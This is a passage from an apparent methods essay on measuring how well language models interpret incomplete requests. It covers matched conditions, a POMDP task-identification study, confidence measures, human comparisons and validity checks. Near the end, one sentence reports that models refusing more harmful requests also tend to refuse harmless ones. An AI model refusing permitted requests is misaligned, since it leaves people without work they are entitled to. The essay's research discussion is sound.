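| Free to ask | The request without the quarter or the team | Yes |
| Told unasked | The request without those details, then a message that supplies them | No |
| No need to ask | The full sales request | Yes |

Each comparison isolates something different:

- "Complete" against "nobody to ask" shows how much the missing details cost, after whatever the model manages to infer or guess.
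- "Free to ask" against "nobody to ask" shows how much the model gains by asking.
- "Told unasked" against "free to ask" shows how much it loses by not asking for what it needs, provided the message has the same content as the user's answers.
- "Complete" against "told unasked" shows whether it has trouble using details that arrive separately from the request.
- "No need to ask" against "free to ask" shows whether its questions depend on something being missing.

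Earlier tests cover parts of this design. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran the first three conditions on software problems, but required models to ask rather than letting them decide whether to ask. HiL-Bench's full-information condition corresponds to "told unasked".

In the software results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the simulated user, judging by how far the answers shifted the meaning of the task description. But Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. The "told unasked" condition, with identical answers given to both models, would have shown whether Haiku's questions missed something important or whether Haiku was worse at repairing code.

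Current models raise the same problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. When a question concerned a requirement the user had left out, the agent then met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements in runs with the original request. The simulated user may have given poor answers, or the agents may have ignored good ones.

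The "no need to ask" condition catches needless questions, which can be common. The models in *PersonaCUABench* asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% concerned an omitted requirement and 53% concerned something the user had already stated. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask more useful questions, reports that methods that ask about incomplete requests at similar rates can differ substantially in accuracy when complete requests are also scored.

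### Two invented models

The scores below are invented. They describe two models that execute complete requests equally well.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 80% |
| Nobody to ask | 30% | 30% |
| Free to ask | 70% | 40% |
| Told unasked | 78% | 78% |
| No need to ask | 80% | 80% |
| Incomplete requests it asked about | 85% | 35% |
| Complete requests it asked about | 5% | 30% |

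An ordinary benchmark would report only the first row and rank the models equal. The other scores show that they differ mainly in asking. Each model scores 30 with nobody to ask and 78 with the answers supplied, a gain of 48 points. Model A recovers 40 of those points (83%) by asking its own questions, while Model B recovers 10 (21%). The question rates also give a d′ for each model, which measures how well its questions separate incomplete requests from complete ones. It is about 2.7 for Model A and about 0.1 for Model B.

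A score from the "free to ask" condition alone would be misleading. Suppose a third model scores 50% on complete requests, 20% with nobody to ask, 40% when free to ask and 44% when given the missing information without asking. It ties with Model B at 40%, but it recovers 20 of the 24 available points by asking, the same share as Model A. The third model asks well but executes badly, and Model B does the opposite, so a developer would need to fix different things in each.

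The recovered share is erratic when missing details barely lower performance, because a few lucky runs can then change it a lot. It is useful only for tasks where performance differs widely between the "told unasked" and "nobody to ask" conditions.

*The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) applies a matched design to robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movement. One set of experiments changes only the information in the instructions. Another keeps the sequence of steps fixed and changes only how the robot receives it, which isolates problems with execution. The robot attempts each version of a task 10 times, but the analysis calculates the difference between versions within each task and then treats the task as the unit of analysis. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so an evaluator with 40 tasks and 10 attempts at each has 400 results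 but only 40 independent comparisons.

### A hidden task among fifteen candidates

Another way to keep execution out of the score is to end the test before the model starts the task. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) scores only the conversation in which the model finds out what the user wants.

A POMDP, or *partially observable Markov decision process*, is a mathematical description of making decisions step by step without seeing everything that matters. A doctor is in this position, because the disease is hidden and each test reveals a little more about it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. In this study, the parts are:

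- *The state* consists of the task the user really wants, the user's current idea of it, and the conversation so far. The model sees only the conversation.
- *The actions* are to reply, usually with a question, or to commit to a task, which ends the conversation.
- *The transition* is the user's response. One language model answers as the user and another updates the user's idea of what they want, while the real task stays fixed.
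- *The reward* rises when the model ranks the right task highly and falls slightly with every turn.

After each turn, the researchers have the model rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation. The candidates never appear in the conversation with the user, so they can't serve as hints there.

The tasks come from a shopping benchmark, GDPval and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. For shopping, the wrong candidates are 14 other products from the same Amazon search. For the other two, a language model creates the wrong candidates by changing details of the real task. For example, one GDPval task is to draft a letter of intent for buying a commercial property, and its wrong candidates have different buyers, addresses, prices and deposits.

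Each user starts with an abstract, moderate or concrete request. For a toy excavator, the abstract request is "I need something to keep him busy". The moderate one mentions a fun toy that will hold his attention, and the concrete one describes a small child who loves big construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys. Conversations last up to 15 turns.

The main measure is how often the model ranks the right task first when it commits. Guessing would score 6.7%. With abstract requests, 14 models averaged 22.0% on shopping, 27.6% on GDPval and 32.2% on Terminal-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on GDPval (40.0%) and Terminal-Bench (61.2%). These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

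The reward gives partial credit:

reward = 1.5 × *r* − 0.02 × *T*

Here *T* is the number of turns, and *r* falls in equal steps from 1 if the right task is ranked first to 0 if it is ranked last. A model that ranks the right task second after one turn scores 1.37, while one that ranks it first after 15 turns scores 1.20. The reward can therefore be higher for a quick answer that is nearly right than for a slow one that is right, which would suit a customer browsing for toys better than a manager who needs one particular report.

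### Measuring confidence

A model that ranks the right task first may be sure of it or may have guessed. To find out, Dai and colleagues assign the candidates random letters from A to O and read the probability the model gives to each letter. They then calculate the *normalised entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its belief:

*H* = −(Σ *b* × log *b*) / log 15

Each *b* is the probability of one candidate. *H* is 1 when the model gives all 15 candidates equal probability and 0 when it gives one candidate all the probability. If only two tasks remain possible and they are equally likely, *H* is log 2/log 15, or 0.26. The fall in *H* between the start and the commitment measures how much uncertainty the conversation removed.

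Combining correctness with confidence gives four outcomes. The table shows how often they occurred for three of the models on GDPval with abstract requests.

| Outcome | Right task first? | Confident? | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently correct | Yes | Yes | 24.2% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Lucky | Yes | No | 14.7% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Confidently wrong | No | Yes | 16.8% | 31.6% | 48.4% |
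| Honestly uncertain | No | No | 44.2% | 46.3% | 33.7% |

When Qwen3.5-397B was confident, it was right 59% of the time (24.2 out of 41.0), compared with only 19% for GPT-5.4-mini. A user would have much more reason to check GPT-5.4-mini's assumptions, even though it was confident more often.

The label "honestly uncertain" is generous, because the model spread its belief over several tasks but still committed to one, and the user would not see its doubt. "Confident" is a relative label, because the dividing line is the median entropy of all the runs in the comparison. The same behaviour could therefore count as confident in one comparison and uncertain in another.

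### Evidence that interpretation is separate

Three results suggest to Dai and colleagues that identifying a task is partly separate from being able to do it.

On the original shopping benchmark, where the request is complete, all 14 models scored between 81.1% and 88.4%. With abstract requests, they identified between 8% and 54% of the products. This is good evidence that scores on complete requests don't predict scores on abstract ones. It is weaker evidence that the models are equally good at shopping, because the original benchmark may be too easy to separate them.

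Execution scores vary much more on GDPval and Terminal-Bench. Differences in execution accounted for 43% of the variation in how highly models ranked the right task on GDPval and 50% on Terminal-Bench. Another 39% on each came from differences that execution did not explain, and the rest was presumably noise. The evidence for the 39% component is stronger on Terminal-Bench, where 1.7% of resampled estimates fell below zero, than on GDPval, where 5.5% did.

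Models that did well in one domain also tended to do well in the others, though the agreement was moderate. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.62, and 0.58 after an adjustment for execution. W is 1 when all the rankings match, but it averages 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. The two values correspond to average correlations of about 0.43 and 0.37 between pairs of domains.

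Some of that agreement may reflect how soon each model stops asking questions. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns in every domain, while Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine. Stopping early could lower a model's scores in every domain, however well it interprets the answers. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-9B still identified only 15.8% of the products despite its longer conversations. Making every model ask the same number of questions would show how much of the agreement remains.

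The researchers also switched reasoning off, or set it as low as each model allowed. A model that could think before replying might notice that it knew too little to commit. The execution scores for GDPval and Terminal-Bench came from a public leaderboard. If those runs used more reasoning, the difference in settings could account for part of the supposedly separate component.

### People in the model's place

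Dai and colleagues measured human performance by having 50 paid participants take the assistant's role in the shopping test. Each participant talked to the simulated user about one of five products and then ranked the candidates. Participants ranked the right product first in 48% of conversations, a higher rate than any of the 14 models achieved.

This figure isn't comparable with the averages of 22% to 32%, because the people received concrete requests. On such requests, the models averaged 27.9% on the full set of shopping tasks, 88.0% on GDPval and 78.1% on Terminal-Bench. The concrete requests for professional work include the output file's name and the most important numbers, so they leave little to find out. The human advantage applies to shopping, and nobody has measured whether people have one on GDPval or Terminal-Bench.

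Even within shopping, it varies from product to product:

| Product | People | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antacid | 67% | 8% | 38% |
| Wellington boots | 50% | 8% | 23% |
| Travel mug | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Dog treats | 67% | 96% | 100% |
| Toiletry bag | 33% | 23% | 69% |
| All five | 48% | 26% | 37% |

The models' overall result comes largely from the dog treats. Without them, the human lead grows, with people at 44% and no model above about 23%. Because one product changes the result so much, it doesn't support a precise estimate of the gap between people and models. Some of the failures also may not matter to a shopper. If two travel mugs differ only in ways the user never thought about, a model that chooses the other one has hardly misunderstood the request.

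People also earned a lower average reward than every model, 0.64 compared with 0.70 to 1.10. Even if they had all used the full 15 turns, that reward implies that when they missed the right product, they ranked it around eleventh on average, which is worse than a random order. They probably chose a favourite and paid little attention to the other 14. The reward is therefore a poor way to compare people with models, and the share of correct first choices is fairer.

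### Better questions or better guesses

People might have done better because they asked better questions or because they drew better conclusions from the answers. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues gave models the conversations that people had led and asked the models to rank the candidates. The median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight models beat the people who had asked the questions.

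This is the most informative experiment in the study because it changed only the conversation and kept the same models and candidates. It shows that the models could use the information once someone had obtained it. In the sales example, they resemble an analyst who writes the right report after a colleague has questioned the manager.

The result doesn't establish that people asked better questions, since they may just have asked more. A model that usually stops after one turn would benefit from almost any longer conversation. Cutting the human conversations to the length of the models' would separate the quality of the questions from their number. Another test would be to have people rank the candidates after reading the models' conversations, and check whether they rank them less well than after reading the human ones.

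An older study, *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), supports the idea that models can infer a task well from evidence they already have. In its benchmark, AmbiBench, the solver labels sentences X or Y according to a hidden rule. If "The duck is in the canyon" gets an X, the rule could concern animals or outdoor places. If a sentence about a researcher in a meadow then gets a Y, the rule must concern animals. The solver only has to write one letter, so execution has almost no effect on the score.

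The best OpenAI models of the time were nearly as accurate as people when the instruction stated the rule. When both had to infer the rule from up to 20 examples, the models did better than people but worse than an ideal learner that answers perfectly as soon as the examples determine the rule. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the models' performance superhuman, because the human participants may have become tired or distracted.

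AmbiBench supplied the examples, and participants couldn't request more. In the shopping study, the assistant had to obtain the evidence, so the human lead there doesn't conflict with AmbiBench's results. The two studies suggest that the models' main weakness was gathering information, though they use very different models and tasks.

### Simulated and real shoppers

The shopping results also depend on whether the simulated user behaves like a customer. Dai and colleagues recruited other people to play the user, each with a product from their own purchase history. Three models talked to these people and to simulated users who wanted the same products. On average, the models identified 40.9% of the products when talking to people and 42.0% when talking to simulated users.

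The models differed in ways that the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 identified 50.0% with people and 36.5% with simulated users. Qwen3.5-9B's rates, inferred from the averages, were lower with people (about 29%) than with simulated users (about 42%). There were only about 25 people for each model, so both differences could be chance, but the simulator may also suit some models better than others.

GPT-5.4 also took longer to commit here, 10 to 12 turns compared with one or two in the main experiments. The more concrete requests can't explain this, because its rewards on the five products from the human study imply that it sometimes committed after about one turn there too. Something else in the set-up must have changed, so the check is weak evidence about the short conversations behind GPT-5.4's main results. The change also suggests that a model's readiness to commit is less fixed than it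 appeared from its consistency across domains.

The people in this check knew exactly what they had bought, so it can't show whether the simulator is realistic for abstract requests, where the user has only a vague wish. The simulator's instructions let it reply that it has no preference yet when a question goes beyond its current idea. Real customers do this too, and how often they do it affects how much a good question can achieve.

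### Training a model to find the task

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate 500 selected conversations. In reinforcement learning, it talked with the simulated user and received a larger reward when the right product ranked higher.

| | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product first | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
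| Reward | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Confidently wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Honestly uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| Uncertainty removed by the conversation | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Training improved accuracy, although the smaller gain from imitation could be due to chance. The largest change was in confidence, as many wrong answers moved from "confidently wrong" to "honestly uncertain". That could help developers stop a model from acting when it is unsure.

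But the conversations removed less uncertainty after training than before. The untrained model's reduction was larger partly because it often gave high probability to the wrong product. A fall in entropy is a good sign only if probability is shifting towards the right answer, so evaluators should always report accuracy alongside it. On the five products from the human study, the trained versions scored 22.5% and 27.5%, far below the human score of 48%.

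Dai and colleagues didn't report whether training changed how well the model executed complete shopping tasks. If interpretation had improved while execution stayed the same, that would have been more direct evidence that the two abilities are separate than a correlation between scores.

In AmbiBench, Tamkin and colleagues trained a model on 272 examples with ambiguous rules, and it improved on rules it had not practised. As a control, they trained on similar examples without the ambiguity. This produced no improvement, so the first model must have learned something about resolving ambiguity, not just the format of the test.

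### Measuring each ability in several ways

Dai and colleagues measured interpretation the same way in all three domains, by having a model rank 15 candidates after talking to a simulated user. They took the execution scores from other kinds of tests. Models may therefore score consistently well or badly on interpretation across the domains because of the shared method rather than a general ability to interpret requests.

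To separate the two, an evaluator has to measure every ability by several methods and use every method for several abilities. A test of interpretation, goal discovery and execution might look like this:

| Ability | Software | Office work | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Asking for details missing from a bug report | Asking a real manager for the missing quarter and team | Asking for the fact missing from a logic problem |
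| Goal discovery | Finding out what an undocumented tool is for | Working out the next report from a folder of old ones | Playing games without instructions, such as ARC-AGI-3 |
| Execution | Fixing the bug from a full report | Writing the report from a full request | Solving a complete problem |

Each model gets nine scores, and an evaluator who tests many models can calculate the 36 correlations between them. Nine of these compare the same ability across two methods, nine compare two abilities within one method, and 18 compare different abilities across different methods. Campbell and Fiske divide their checks for convergent and discriminant validity into four requirements for such a table:

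1. Scores for the same ability from different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between scores that share neither ability nor method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different abilities measured by the same method.
4. The abilities should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the evaluator uses.

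Campbell and Fiske found that tests often fail the third requirement. In one of their examples, researchers measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of the two traits correlated at .74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only .13. The scores depended far more on the measurement method than on courtesy.

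AI benchmarks have a similar problem. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as a shared subject did. When they divided scoring formats only into scoring by a language model and all other scoring, a shared subject no longer predicted closer agreement. If a language model scores all the tests of interpretation and programs score all the tests of execution, interpretation and execution could look like separate abilities only because they were scored differently.

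*Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) describes an assessment that passes this kind of test. It uses three automated graders to assess three skills in working with AI. Grades for the same skill from different graders correlated at an average of 0.49. Grades for different skills correlated at 0.08 when they came from the same grader and 0.06 when they came from different graders. In a group of learners who were either strong or weak at everything, the three skills correlated at an average of 0.41, so the method can also detect a shared ability. This was an easier test than the one proposed here, because three automated graders are more alike than a logic problem and a conversation with a manager.

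### What would count as one ability

If tests of interpretation correlated with tests of execution as strongly as they correlated with one another, interpretation and execution would look like one ability. Pairs like the invented Models A and B would then be rare, because models that execute equally well would also recover about the same share of lost success by asking questions. The same comparison applies to goal discovery.

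Measurement error makes two abilities look more separate than they are, because it lowers the correlation between their tests. The simplest correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a test's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself. Suppose interpretation and execution correlate at a moderate 0.60, and their tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The corrected correlation would be 0.60/√(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.93, which is close to the 1.0 expected if both tests measured a single ability.

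*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds a fuller version of this correction into Campbell and Fiske's method. It uses several indicators for each combination of ability and method, corrects the correlations for measurement error, and formally tests whether one group of correlations is higher than another. Its example uses data from 18,047 people.

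No evaluator has that many language models. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with true values from about 0.10 to 0.86, and even with 50 models the range is 0.39 to 0.75. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, which widens these ranges. Huang and colleagues used only five models in *AM-Bench*, so the changes in rank they found between complete and incomplete requests are suggestive at most.

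The general factor creates another difficulty. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, all 36 correlations will be high, and the differences between them will be small and hard to detect. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main component from the scores and comparing what is left. This shows whether interpretation is partly distinct from general capability.

A strong negative correlation doesn't prove that two abilities are separate either. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and a single readiness to refuse could explain both results. Similarly, a readiness to ask questions could raise a model's score on incomplete requests and lower it on complete ones. An evaluator who entered these two scores into the table as separate abilities would be measuring one habit twice. Interpretation therefore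 needs a measure that accounts for both kinds of request, such as d′ or the recovered share.
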